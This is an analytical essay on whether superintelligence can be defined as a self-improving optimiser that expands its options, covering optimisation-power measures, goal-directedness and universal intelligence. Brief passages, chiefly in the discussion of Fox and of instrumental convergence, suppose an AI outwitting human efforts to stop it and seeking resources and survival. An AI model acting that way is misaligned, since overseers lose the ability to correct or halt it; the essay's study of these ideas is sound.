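# Superintelligence defined as a self-improving optimiser that expands its options: what the definition says and whether it captures intelligence

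## The proposed definition and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is usually defined by comparison with people, as a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted humans. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, and most people who have written about it since have had machines in mind. Another definition, called the proposed definition in this report, makes no comparison with people. It defines superintelligence as a goal-directed process that improves itself and whose choices expand its options.

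The definition has no known founding text. Its parts have separate histories, and the clause about options resembles other ideas but has no direct source. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026), for instance, starts from William James's view of intelligence as flexibility in solving problems and adds that living things also open new regions of problem space and keep what they gain, in a kind of "intelligence ratchet". That comes close to expanding one's options, though the paper is about intelligence in general and sets no condition for superintelligence.

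The proposed definition contains three conditions:

1. The process optimises. It pushes outcomes towards those that rank higher in some ordering.
2. The process improves itself.
3. The choices that the process makes expand its options.

A process has to meet all three conditions. The definition doesn't specify how much the process must understand about the world it acts in.

### A robot in a building

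The example of a delivery robot illustrates the terms. The robot works in a building with a corridor, a store room, an office, a charging room and a cellar. The cellar is at the foot of a step that the robot can roll down but cannot climb. A parcel lies in the store room.

The robot is the agent, the system that chooses actions. The environment is everything those actions affect, such as the parcel and the battery. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. The robot can be in five places, the parcel can be in six (the same five or the robot's tray), and the battery can be full or low, so there are 5 × 6 × 2 = 60 states. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, written π(s) = a, where s is the state and a is the action. A preference ordering ranks outcomes from best to worst, whether or not the robot wants anything. Here, the parcel in the office with a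 full battery ranks first, the parcel in the office with a low battery ranks second, and all other outcomes rank below these.

In practice a robot never has the state itself to go on, only camera images and a battery reading. The computer scientist Pei Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a paper of 2019, therefore describes an agent by three sequences: the percepts it receives, the internal states it passes through and the actions it carries out. (His "states" are inside the agent; the sixty above describe the whole situation.)

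Under the first condition, a policy that gets the parcel to the office from most starting states counts as optimising, while rolling about at random does not.

The third condition requires a way to count options, and the crudest is to count the places the robot can still reach. It can reach five from the corridor but only one from the cellar. If a key in the charging room works a lift to three more rooms upstairs, picking up the key raises the count from five to eight. Even with this simple count, the word "expand" is ambiguous. Suppose a flood is closing the building room by room. The robot's best choice may leave it with fewer options than before, but more than any other choice would have. On the plain reading of "expand", which is to have more options than before, the robot then fails the condition even though it made the best choice available.

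The second condition is the least clear of the three. A robot that tests variants of its route planner overnight and keeps the fastest has improved itself in one sense. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with a more demanding notion, recursive self-improvement, in which a system expands its capacity to improve, not just its performance at a task. To meet that standard, the robot would have to improve how it finds better planners. It is also unclear what "itself" covers. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), recursive improvement can run through an arrangement of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing hardware, with no single program rewriting its own code. In that case, the whole arrangement is what improves. A robot that alters its own program is also one of the things its actions affect, so agent and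 environment can no longer be cleanly separated.

A system can easily meet one condition without the other. If the parcel's recipient works in the cellar, a robot that delivers it there and strands itself has optimised but lost options. A robot that collects every key in the building but delivers nothing has plenty of options and does badly by its ordering. Reading a preference for keys into the ordering afterwards would make this robot count as an optimiser, but only by changing the standard it was meant to be judged by.

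To illustrate understanding, suppose one robot works out its route from a map, while another looks up each action in a table of sixty entries that an engineer filled in beforehand. The map is a simple world model, which is information inside an agent that can be used to predict the effects of its actions. The two robots may behave identically in this building until someone moves a wall, and until then the three conditions as worded do not distinguish between them.

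### Two definitions that compare with humans

The older of the two standard definitions comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) describes a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine would be better at it than people and could design still better machines. Good held that an "intelligence explosion" would then follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

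In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that is "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, and he listed social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science among the fields he meant. He left open whether it is conscious and what it is made of, allowing for both a digital computer and cultured brain tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and perform much worse than a single human brain in many fields. For example, he noted that one cannot hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 book on the subject also defines superintelligence by comparison with humans, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

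Neither Good nor Bostrom includes self-improvement in his definition. Good derives it as a consequence. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which predates the book, treats it as a route to superintelligence. In one scenario, an easily modifiable "seed AI" makes a smarter version of itself, which does the same again, each cycle faster than the last. The proposed definition makes self-improvement part of what superintelligence is. It also drops the word "intellect", which Bostrom partly relied on to exclude companies.

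### Where "super" would go

Good and Bostrom each say what a superintelligence must be better than, but the proposed definition does not. Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, borrows a distinction from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap between concepts that sort things into classes (metal or not metal), those that compare them (warmer), and those that assign them numbers (temperature in degrees). The omission is a problem because "super" implies at least a comparison, while the proposed definition only sorts systems into superintelligent and not superintelligent.

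Worse, two of the definition's three conditions are about change, but "super" refers to a level of ability. A system can improve and gain options while still having modest abilities. The delivery robot can meet all three conditions by bringing parcels to the office, tuning its planner overnight and picking up the lift key, yet nobody would call it a superintelligence.

There are large examples as well as toy ones. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Magnus Vinding discusses the technology writer Ramez Naam's suggestion that the chip maker Intel is already a self-improving "superintelligence", in the sense of being extraordinarily good at achieving goals. Vinding argues that superhuman abilities are already used to build superhuman abilities, since computer programs do calculations for designers that no person could do, and that the result so far has been continued growth without an abrupt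 explosion. Intel arguably meets the proposed definition, because it pursues goals, can use its chips to design better ones, and opens new lines of business through its successes. Bostrom's definition excludes it. If Intel counts, then superintelligence has existed for decades and we need another word for what people are worried about.

There are several ways to make the definition require a particular level of ability again. One is to set a threshold on some scale, such as optimisation power, which measures how improbable it is that a random outcome would be at least as good as the one achieved. But the threshold would need a justification, and the obvious one is that it marks the limit of human ability. Another is to add the comparison with humans openly, but the proposed definition would then supplement Good's and Bostrom's rather than replace them. A third is to read "super" as meaning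 that the system never stops improving and expanding its options. No finite period of behaviour could show that, and a process that has improved for years may still level off at an unimpressive level of ability.

Comparing machines with humans is also imprecise. The online *Superintelligence Reading Group* points out that "human level" is ambiguous about which tasks count, which humans and how many of them are the comparison, and whether doing a worse job more cheaply is enough. Machines long ago displaced most people from farming, so if the test is replacing workers, farm machinery may already have passed it. Writers also disagree about whom a superintelligence must surpass. Good compares it with any one person, however clever, and Bostrom with the best human brains, whereas Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe an intelligence explosion as ending in systems that far surpass biological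 humanity as a whole, a much more demanding standard. Still, an imprecise threshold is better than none, and all these versions classify the delivery robot the same way.

### What a definition has to do

A strict definition gives conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. A condition is necessary if nothing qualifies without it, and sufficient if anything that meets it qualifies. For example, having the parcel on its tray at some point is necessary for the robot to deliver it, but not sufficient. One can therefore challenge the proposed definition by describing either a superintelligence that lacks one of the three conditions or something that meets all three but is not a superintelligence. The delivery robot is a counterexample of the second kind.

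Wang separates a dictionary definition, which records how people use a word, from a working definition, which prescribes a use for some purpose. The proposed definition is a working definition, so counterexamples that show it departs from ordinary usage do not refute it. But a working definition must still meet certain standards, and Wang takes four from Carnap, who set them out while trying to make the concept of probability exact.

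The first is similarity to the concept that people already have. Carnap allowed some departure from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on him repeats his example of biologists who stopped classing whales as fish, against common usage, because the narrower concept served their research better. Chen imagines a definition that departs too far, in which intelligence is the time a subject takes to run 100 metres. This is exact and simple but has nothing to do with intelligence. Wang says the concept has to fit an ordinary human being and should not be so broad that it includes a program for sorting lists.

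Wang also warns against a definition so human-centred that it makes non-human intelligence impossible. This warning favours the proposed definition over Good's and Bostrom's less than it may seem to, because they use human beings only as a standard of comparison, and a machine quite unlike us can still exceed us.

The next standard is exactness. A definition should draw a sharp boundary or, if the concept comes in degrees, provide a way to determine the degree. Wang advises against defining intelligence through other vague words, such as "mind" or "thinking", without defining those first. "Goal-directed", "improves" and "options" are also vague until someone supplies a measure for each. The proposed definition still has an advantage in principle, because researchers have at least tried to devise measures for its parts, whereas "general wisdom" in Bostrom's list has no obvious unit.

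A definition is fruitful, in Carnap's sense, if it helps people to state general laws. Good's definition does well by this standard because the argument for an intelligence explosion starts from it, whether or not one accepts the argument's conclusion. The proposed definition has its best chance of being fruitful if instrumental convergence holds widely. This is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same means, such as resources and survival. A definition that mentions options would then pick out something that many capable agents have in common. If the claim holds only in special cases, the third condition is an extra requirement with little justification.

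Carnap gave the last criterion, simplicity, the least weight, and used it to choose between concepts that do about equally well on the others. The proposed definition fits in one sentence, but only because the terms it uses have long definitions of their own.

These four criteria are matters of degree, and they trade off against one another. Chen, following Carnap, says it makes little sense to call a definition of this sort right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory than its rivals. He sensibly adds that it should not fail badly on any of the four.

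### Fox's list and his choice

Joshua Fox, who writes on the risks of AI, defined superintelligence in earlier articles as an AI that far outdoes humans in all areas, which he admits was the easy way out. His later essay, *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about*, considers eight ways to characterize it.

Fox does not define superintelligence by its likeness to human intelligence. Seven billion human minds already existed when he wrote, and a few more would only extend existing economic trends, though emulated brains that ran on fewer resources could have an extreme economic effect. Nor does he require consciousness, because a machine about to cure ageing or turn the solar system into computing hardware would matter to us whether or not it felt anything. Outperforming humans in some areas is not enough, since chess programs do that. Fox accepts that outperforming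 them in all areas is sufficient, but denies that it is necessary. A machine that far surpassed everyone at everything except fine cooking would not meet Good's definition but could still conquer the earth.

Two of his candidates, self-improvement and optimisation power, reappear in the proposed definition. He sets self-improvement aside as a means of reaching superintelligence, since a machine built superhuman but unable to improve itself would concern him just as much. He finds optimisation power too loose. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used the idea to sum up some seventy authors, describing intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and he doubts that this singles out the entities that could radically change the human future. Legg and Hutter's formal score for the same ability, another candidate, is impossible to compute, and even a usable approximation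 would only let us compare intelligence by that metric.

The proposed definition combines these two rejected candidates and adds a third condition. I think this helps only one of them, because extra conditions narrow a concept. They can help with the objection that optimisation power includes too much, but not with the objection that self-improvement excludes something that belongs, since anything that fails the self-improvement condition also fails the combined definition.

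Fox prefers to speak of an agent "able and motivated to outwit humans". Outwitting someone takes more than achieving a goal against their will. An airport train carries a passenger who boarded by mistake to the wrong terminal, and a virus spreads whether or not its host wants it to, but neither pursues complex goals in a complex environment. Outwitting also doesn't require full generality. A machine that tricks its way past every human effort to stop it from making paperclips has outwitted us even if it doesn't know how to make a cheesecake.

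Fox wants to identify which machines should worry us, and for that purpose his answer is better than any other on the list. As a definition of superintelligence, it is awkward because it includes the word "motivated". Fox says that a harmful AI and a helpful one need not differ in architecture, only in goals. Two machines of identical ability could therefore be classified differently, and he has to bring the helpful one back in as a secondary concern. Without the motive, the definition describes the ability to get one's way against human opposition, which is again a comparison with humans, though in a contest rather than on a set of tasks. The closest part of the proposed definition is the clause about options, since an agent that can outwit people can keep courses of action open while they try to close them. But an agent can also gain options when nobody opposes it, as the robot does when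 it picks up the key.

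## Optimisation power: how far a process steers the outcome

The proposed definition could require a particular level of ability by setting a threshold on optimisation power. Yudkowsky set out this measure in two short 2008 essays, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. His example is a Toyota Corolla, which has something like 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the ways to arrange that many atoms would make a car, let alone one that a driver would like as much. Optimisation power measures how small a share of the possible outcomes are at least as good as the one a process produced. The process need not be a mind, so natural selection counts too.

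The calculation has four steps:

1. List the possible outcomes and put a measure on them, which means giving each a weight. The simplest choice is to count each outcome once.
2. Rank the outcomes by the preference ordering of the process.
3. Find the share of the total weight that belongs to outcomes at least as good as the one that happened.
4. Take minus the logarithm of that share to base 2.

The optimisation power of an outcome x, measured in bits, is −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x). Each extra bit means that this probability is half as large.

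A panel of 20 on/off switches, where more "on" is better, has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 settings. Only one has every switch on, so a process that reaches it scores 20 bits, equivalent to odds of about one in a million of picking that setting at random. If the process leaves 18 switches on, 211 settings do at least as well: one with 20 on, 20 with 19 on and 190 with 18 on. The score is then log₂(1,048,576 / 211), about 12.3 bits. With only ten switches on, more than half of all settings do at least as well, and the score falls to 0.8 bits.

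The delivery robot's building has 60 states. In five of them, or one in twelve, the parcel is in the office and the battery is full. Reaching one of these five scores 3.6 bits, the most any robot can score on this list of states, however well it is built. Delivering the parcel with a low battery scores 2.6 bits. If the parcel is anywhere else, the score is zero, because all those states tie for last place.

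A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* gives an extreme example of this, in which an AI's only goal is that a certain coin doesn't land heads the next time someone flips it. The AI vaporises the coin, then builds a vast structure around the sun to power a search for any sign that the coin survived. It scores only about one bit, because half the possible outcomes already met its goal. Someone who needs two switches to be on, and turns them both on, scores two bits. A definition therefore can't identify superintelligence by a threshold in bits unless it also specifies the system's goals and the space of outcomes. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's use of the word "intelligence", which he reserves for efficient optimisation across many domains.

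### What would have happened anyway

Counting each setting of the panel once means assuming that each switch, left to chance, is as likely to be on as off. Other assumptions give different scores. If every number of switches on, from 0 to 20, is equally likely, then 18, 19 and 20 are three of 21 possibilities, and the same result, 18 on, is worth log₂(7), or about 2.8 bits. If the switches have springs that leave each one on nine times in ten, chance alone produces 18 or more about 68% of the time, and the result is worth 0.6 bits. The panel, the ordering and the final setting are the same in all these cases, so the score depends on the chosen measure as well as on the result achieved.

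Yudkowsky proposes weighting outcomes by their probabilities "in the absence of optimization". This gives the score a clear meaning, which is how surprising the outcome would be to someone who thought there was no optimiser. But computing the score requires knowing what would have happened without the optimiser.

A later post on the same problem, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), calls these probabilities the default distribution, which can be either what we would expect if nobody acts or what we would expect after some default action. If the delivery robot stands still, the parcel stays in the store room, so its default chance of reaching the office is zero and the score for delivering it is infinite. If the default is a robot that drives and grabs at random, the parcel occasionally ends up in the office by accident, and the score is finite.

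Someone also has to decide how finely to describe the outcomes. Suppose the store room has a thousand shelf positions and we list each one separately. The parcel now has 1,005 possible places instead of six, and the score for the best delivery rises from 3.6 bits to about 11, although the robot has done the same thing. Commenters objected to this in 2008, and one pointed out that compressing the human genome is probably no harder when the candidates are all programs under ten gigabytes than when they are all programs under one gigabyte. Weighting outcomes by their real probabilities removes much of the problem, because dividing the store room into a thousand positions does not make the parcel any more likely to be there.

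A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* notes that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and that any sensible baseline probabilities should reflect the difference. The commenter argues that working out this baseline is nearly the whole problem, since it already requires knowing which things are hard to bring about. That seems right for open-ended cases, such as what a company or a civilisation has achieved. The objection is weaker for a panel of switches or a game of chess, where one can estimate the baseline by replacing the optimiser with one that acts at random.

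### Working out what a process prefers

So far the preference ordering has been given in advance. For a living thing, or a machine found already running, an observer has to infer the ordering from behaviour and then use it to score the same behaviour, which risks circularity. Suppose we set each of the 20 switches by a coin flip, then declare that the process preferred the resulting setting to all others. This random process would score the full 20 bits. The economist Robin Hanson raised this worry in response to *Optimization*, arguing that unless we limit the preferences we are willing to consider, we can explain any behaviour as the optimisation of something.

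Yudkowsky replied that a claim about a system's preferences must help predict what happens next, and he measures this by message length. Stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the description of what happens next by more bits than the statement itself takes. Otherwise, calling the system an optimiser gains nothing.

Suppose a process leaves 18 of the 20 switches on, with the fifth and the thirteenth off. It scores 12.3 bits under "more on is better" and 20 bits under "this exact setting is best", a gain of 7.7 bits. But to state the second ordering I must specify which two switches are off, and because there are 190 possible pairs, that takes about 7.6 bits and cancels nearly all of the gain. Suppose I then scramble the panel and let the process run again. If the same two switches end up off, the exact ordering becomes worth the extra bits, because I have already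 stated it and it predicts each new result. If a different pair is off, the exact ordering was wrong and the simpler one still holds.

Measuring optimisation power requires preferences that stay stable long enough to be tested. Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that the things we find it useful to call optimisers mostly have preferences that last longer than the gaps between our observations, and that things of one kind, such as human beings, tend to want similar things. He does not call something an optimiser if it has no stable preference ordering. In biology, for example, one variant of a gene can displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first. A population going through this cycle is not optimising anything, unless the stages of the cycle are valuable in themselves.

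However, too many things would count as having goals if the only test were whether describing them that way predicts what they do. For example, "the coin wants to land heads" perfectly predicts every toss of a coin that always lands heads. Yudkowsky therefore adds that there must be no better description without goals, and "the coin always lands heads" is a better one. By contrast, someone playing chess against Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, could be fairly sure that it would win and have no idea which moves it would make. Describing a system in terms of goals is useful when we can disturb it enough that we can no longer predict its steps but can still predict the result.

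A thermostat is a harder case than either. Set to 20 degrees, it turns the heating on when its sensor reads below 19 and off when the sensor reads above 21. Someone who has never seen the wiring can predict a great deal by assuming that it aims at 20 degrees, for example that the room will return to about 20 after someone opens a window or lights the oven. But someone who knows the wiring can use the on-off rule, which is just as short and predicts more. If someone holds a candle under the sensor, the rule predicts that the room will go cold, whereas the assumption that the thermostat aims at 20 degrees predicts that it will stay warm. On Yudkowsky's criteria, the thermostat is worth calling an optimiser for the first observer but not for the second.

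He accepts this. The criterion concerns what an observer knows, and he says that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to attribute goals even to people. This is awkward for the proposed definition, since whether something is a superintelligence should not depend on how clever the observer is. The solution is to separate the usefulness of speaking of the thermostat's goal, which depends on the observer, from the thermostat's effect on the room. Both observers can agree on how much warmer the room is than it would have been without a thermostat.

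### Goals as predictions

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how goal-directed a system is by how much ascribing a goal to it helps to predict its choices. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us to predict it. They express a candidate goal as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. They then work out how an agent with that goal would behave at every level of competence, from hopeless to perfect, assuming as little else about it as possible. Finally, they pick the level that best predicts the system's actual choices and measure how much better it predicts them than random guessing would.

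In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese to the left or the right with equal chance. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting model assigns the mouse's choices an average log probability of −0.50, while blind guessing gets −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. These figures use natural logarithms, and the score in bits is about 0.28. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, or one bit. A mouse that always runs away from it gets the same score, because the position of the cheese predicts its choices equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could put a minus sign on the score in that case.

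MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness from a system's choices across situations, whereas Yudkowsky measures optimisation power from an outcome. A mouse that picks a direction at random and happens to find the cheese has hit a target covering half the possible outcomes. That counts as one bit of optimisation power, but choosing at random has no goal-directedness. Their measure is also zero for any goal the system cannot affect. When nobody knows the goal, MacDermott and colleagues search a whole class of candidate goals, and Hanson's question then becomes how wide that class may be.

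Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. One of their cases replaces the cheese with a black hole, so that the mouse ends up inside it whichever way the mouse goes. Random wandering and a search for the black hole are then the same behaviour, and whether the measure returns zero depends on how one models the mouse's influence. Their more general objection is that any goal can be made more specific by adding a condition, and it is hard to say in general whether a system was directed at the original goal or the more specific one. A tennis player, for example, might be trying to win or to win by a certain margin. They conclude that a high score shows only that a formal model fits the system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical treatment of Dennett's idea, makes the related point that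 there are in general many ways to interpret one system as an agent.

The objection is weaker than it looks when a test can show that two goals lead to different behaviour. Scrambling the switches, for example, distinguished "as many on as possible" from "all but the fifth and the thirteenth". But the objection still holds when two goals would lead to different behaviour only in situations that never occur. If the office never moves, nobody can learn from a robot's deliveries whether it aims at the office or at a certain spot on the floor.

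### Luck, averages and gambles

A single good outcome may be luck. If 5,000 people each set the panel by flipping coins, we should expect about one of them to get 18 or more switches on, and that person will score at least 12.3 bits without steering anything. Random settings average more than zero because the score cannot go below zero, so bad accidents never offset good ones. A real optimiser has to beat the average for repeated coin flipping, which is about 1.2 bits per attempt.

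*Towards Measures of Optimisation* accordingly defines the power of an action as the average score over the outcomes it might lead to. A machine that gets exactly 18 switches on every time averages 12.3 bits, and after a few runs no one would put this down to luck. The average also addresses a problem that a reader raised under the original essay. Scores for independent outcomes add up, so a machine that always solves an eight-state puzzle (3 bits) has exerted 6 bits after two puzzles and 300 after a hundred, even though it is no stronger on the hundredth puzzle than on the first. The reader suggested distinguishing the total pressure a system has exerted from its power, which is the average per attempt.

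Another comment criticises using the score as evidence that an optimiser was at work. If we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, then an outcome worth 10 bits counts against an optimiser, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 times. Similarly, if the only machine that could have touched the panel always turns every switch on, then finding only 18 on rules it out. Deciding whether an optimiser was at work requires comparing the probability of the exact outcome with the optimiser and without it. The score in bits reflects only the probability without the optimiser, and it includes all the better outcomes along with the actual one.

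The ordering also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another, which matters when we take averages. Suppose each switch lights a lamp and all lamps are equally valuable. One machine always turns on 18. Another turns on all 20 half the time and only 15 the other half, so it averages 17.5 lamps and is the worse machine. Yet it averages 12.8 bits against the first machine's 12.3, because the logarithm gives such a high score to the perfect result, which is rare among the possible outcomes.

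The natural remedy is to replace the ordering with utilities, but this is surprisingly difficult because utilities have no natural zero or unit. Adding ten to all of them, or doubling them all, leaves the agent's choices unchanged, so a good measure should stay the same too. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring every utility from the worst outcome and calculating what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The resulting score is unaffected by such changes, but it depends on the worst outcome listed, even if that outcome cannot happen. For example, if three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 2, reaching the best one scores 0.58 bits. Adding a fourth outcome worth −1,000, with no chance of happening, raises that score to 1.58 bits.

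The same post examines an approach by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who showed that maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising the number of bits needed to describe the world, in a code that gives short descriptions to good outcomes. But each extra bit in this code is just one extra unit of utility, so doubling all the utilities doubles the number of bits. The post finds no version of the measure that meets all its requirements.

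Some formal work avoids the difficulty by taking optimising power as an input. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) treats it as an adjustable parameter. In its main example, the Boltzmann optimiser, a setting of 0 leaves the initial probabilities of four states unchanged. At 1, the two more valuable states become likelier than they were initially, and at 10, only the most valuable one does. This helps in studying what happens to human values as optimisation gets stronger. But another optimiser in the paper puts all the probability on the best state at any setting above 0, so the parameter can't be used to compare different kinds of optimiser, which a threshold for superintelligence would require.

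### Flint's account, and a ball in a valley

All the measures so far compare a result with a world in which the optimiser is missing or acts at random. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), the AI researcher Alex Flint instead looks at how a whole physical system changes over time, including both the optimiser and what it acts on. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve from any of a broad set of starting configurations (the basin of attraction) towards a much smaller set of target configurations, even when disturbed along the way.

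One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts from a guess, works out which direction reduces the error, takes a small step that way and repeats. If someone overwrites the current guess while the program is running, it continues from the new number and still arrives at 1.414. Most software would crash or return a wrong answer after such a change. A team building a house behaves like the program, since it will put back a wall that somebody removes overnight. Billiard balls in motion do not, because nudging one of them changes where they all come to rest. A satellite does not either, because it stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it.

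Flint's account also handles two cases from Daniel Filan that cause trouble for measures based on improbability. The first is a bottle cap, which keeps the water in a bottle. Flint's account does not count this as optimisation, because the water stays inside rather than moving there from a larger set of arrangements, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in. The cap appears to be a powerful optimiser on the improbability measures because the arrangements with all the molecules inside are a minute fraction of those where each may be inside or out. The second case is a person's liver. Without it the person would stop earning money, so comparing outcomes with and without the liver seems to make it an optimiser of income. Flint replies that the person and the economy together are an optimising system, and that the question of which part does the optimising need not have an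 answer, like the question of whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

The two accounts differ on a ball rolling into a valley. Suppose the valley is divided into 1,024 equal patches, only one of which is the bottom, and lower is better. If the baseline is a ball placed at random that stays put, a ball at the bottom has hit a target of one in 1,024, which is 10 bits. If the baseline includes gravity, the ball was certain to get there, so it scores zero. The score therefore depends on whether gravity counts as part of the optimiser or part of the background, and the measure does not specify which.

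The ordering is also suspect, because the only reason to rank lower positions as better is that balls roll down. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers a ball that gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one. We could infer utilities from these frequencies, but using them to score the ball would be circular. A reader of the 2008 essay had made a broader version of the point using the principle of least action, a law of physics by which moving bodies follow paths that make a certain quantity as small as possible (strictly, stationary). These paths are better than any the reader could find, which raises the question of whether the law is infinitely intelligent. Yudkowsky's tests for inferring preferences suggest an answer. Anyone who knows some mechanics can predict the ball's whole path and its timing, so "it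 wants to be low" adds nothing, and the ball, like the coin, doesn't count as an optimiser.

Flint considers the ball an optimising system, though a weak one. It reaches the bottom from anywhere in the valley and recovers from a shove, but a wall across the slope stops it. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom would lift it over the wall. Flint treats this as a difference of degree, measured by how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. In one respect the robot makes the system more fragile, since changing a single bit of its code may disable it. Another small change, such as flipping a sign in a calculation, could make it carry balls uphill. A microscopic change to the ball or the valley generally won't make the ball roll somewhere else. Flint calls the capacity to be redirected by such a small change retargetability, and suggests that it may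 point towards something like an agent.

Flint's approach has a practical advantage, because one can nudge a system and watch what happens without first knowing its preferences. But he doesn't say how small the target set must be, and he provides no common scale for comparing a tree with a chess program. Some goals also have no final target. Flint observes that a bank balance has no upper limit, so a system that tries to increase one just keeps increasing it.

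The two accounts also measure different things. A machine that turns on all 20 switches and then shuts down permanently scores 20 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. On Flint's account, it is an optimising system only while it runs, because if someone flips a switch after that, nothing flips it back. A thermostat keeps meeting Flint's criterion, though in a mild spring the temperature it maintains may be worth very few bits. The proposed definition refers to pushing outcomes up an ordering, which is closer to Yudkowsky's account, but a system that people might try to stop or correct would also need the robustness Flint describes.

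If we follow Flint, the first condition of the proposed definition is easy to meet. Even the ball meets it in a loose sense, and "goal-directed" would have to mean something stronger, such as retargetable, to exclude it. The other two conditions exclude the ball anyway, because it does not improve itself and can reach fewer places once it rests at the bottom than it could from the rim.

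## Breadth, cost and learning: what optimisation power leaves out

A program picking legal moves at random would practically never beat a world chess champion, so Deep Blue's win against Garry Kasparov in 1997 is worth a great many bits of optimisation power. But Deep Blue could only play chess. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Deep Blue also had to examine hundreds of millions of positions a second, and it relied on chess knowledge its engineers had supplied.

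Measuring optimisation power in bits leaves out breadth (how many kinds of problem a system can handle), cost (the resources it uses to handle them) and learning (how efficiently it acquired its skill). Researchers have proposed corrections for all three.

### Breadth: a score over all environments

Legg and Hutter turn their informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's situation is, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's score is

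Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, again from everything that has happened so far.
- E is the set of all environments that have computable probabilities and a total reward of at most 1.
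- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. It depends on a reference machine, the computer that runs the program.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the score, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit in the environment's shortest program. Suppose there are only three environments. In the first, the agent has two buttons, one of which always gives a reward. In the second, it gets a reward only by pressing a different button from last time. The third is chess. Suppose also that their shortest programs are 3, 5 and 10 bits long (realistic ones would be far longer). The table compares a perfect chess program with two simple agents that Legg and Hutter describe. One keeps track of which action has brought the best rewards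 and usually repeats it. The other does the same but also takes its own recent actions into account. The rewards in the table are made up.

| Environment | Weight | Chess program | Table learner | Table learner with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button pays | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Switching pays | 1/32 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Chess | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score Υ | | 0.001 | 0.122 | 0.141 |

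The table learner's score is 0.9/8 + 0.3/32, or about 0.122, which is more than a hundred times the chess program's. Legg and Hutter also rank such a learner above Deep Blue, because the learner can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

The weights must be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. They favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58 for k = 5. The weights are meant to reward agents that expect the simpler pattern. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the definition.

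Averaging over environments also reduces the role of luck. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?". Anyone who says yes gets the note, except at the thirteenth, when the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A clever person learns to say yes and is shot, while someone who misses the pattern may survive. Continuing with what has worked still does well on average, because an environment with a special exception at step thirteen generally takes a longer program to describe, so it counts for less.

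AIXI, a theoretical agent that always chooses the action with the greatest expected reward under these weights, is at the top of the scale. Legg and Hutter call it "super intelligent", so their scale gives "super" a meaning that doesn't depend on a comparison with humans. They leave open how well a human would score, since much of the brain is specialised for handling signals from our sense organs.

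Near the top of the scale, however, agents with very different abilities can get almost the same score. In the example, an agent that is perfect at both button games and hopeless at chess scores 0.156, and an agent that is perfect at everything scores 0.157. The same happens with infinitely many environments. The weights add up to at most 1, so all the environments beyond some length of description share very little weight. A threshold for superintelligence would have to depend on tiny differences in the score, although those differences might represent most of science and engineering.

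### Computing the score and choosing the machine

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although no finite set of tests can prove that a sequence has none. If they defined randomness by a fixed set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

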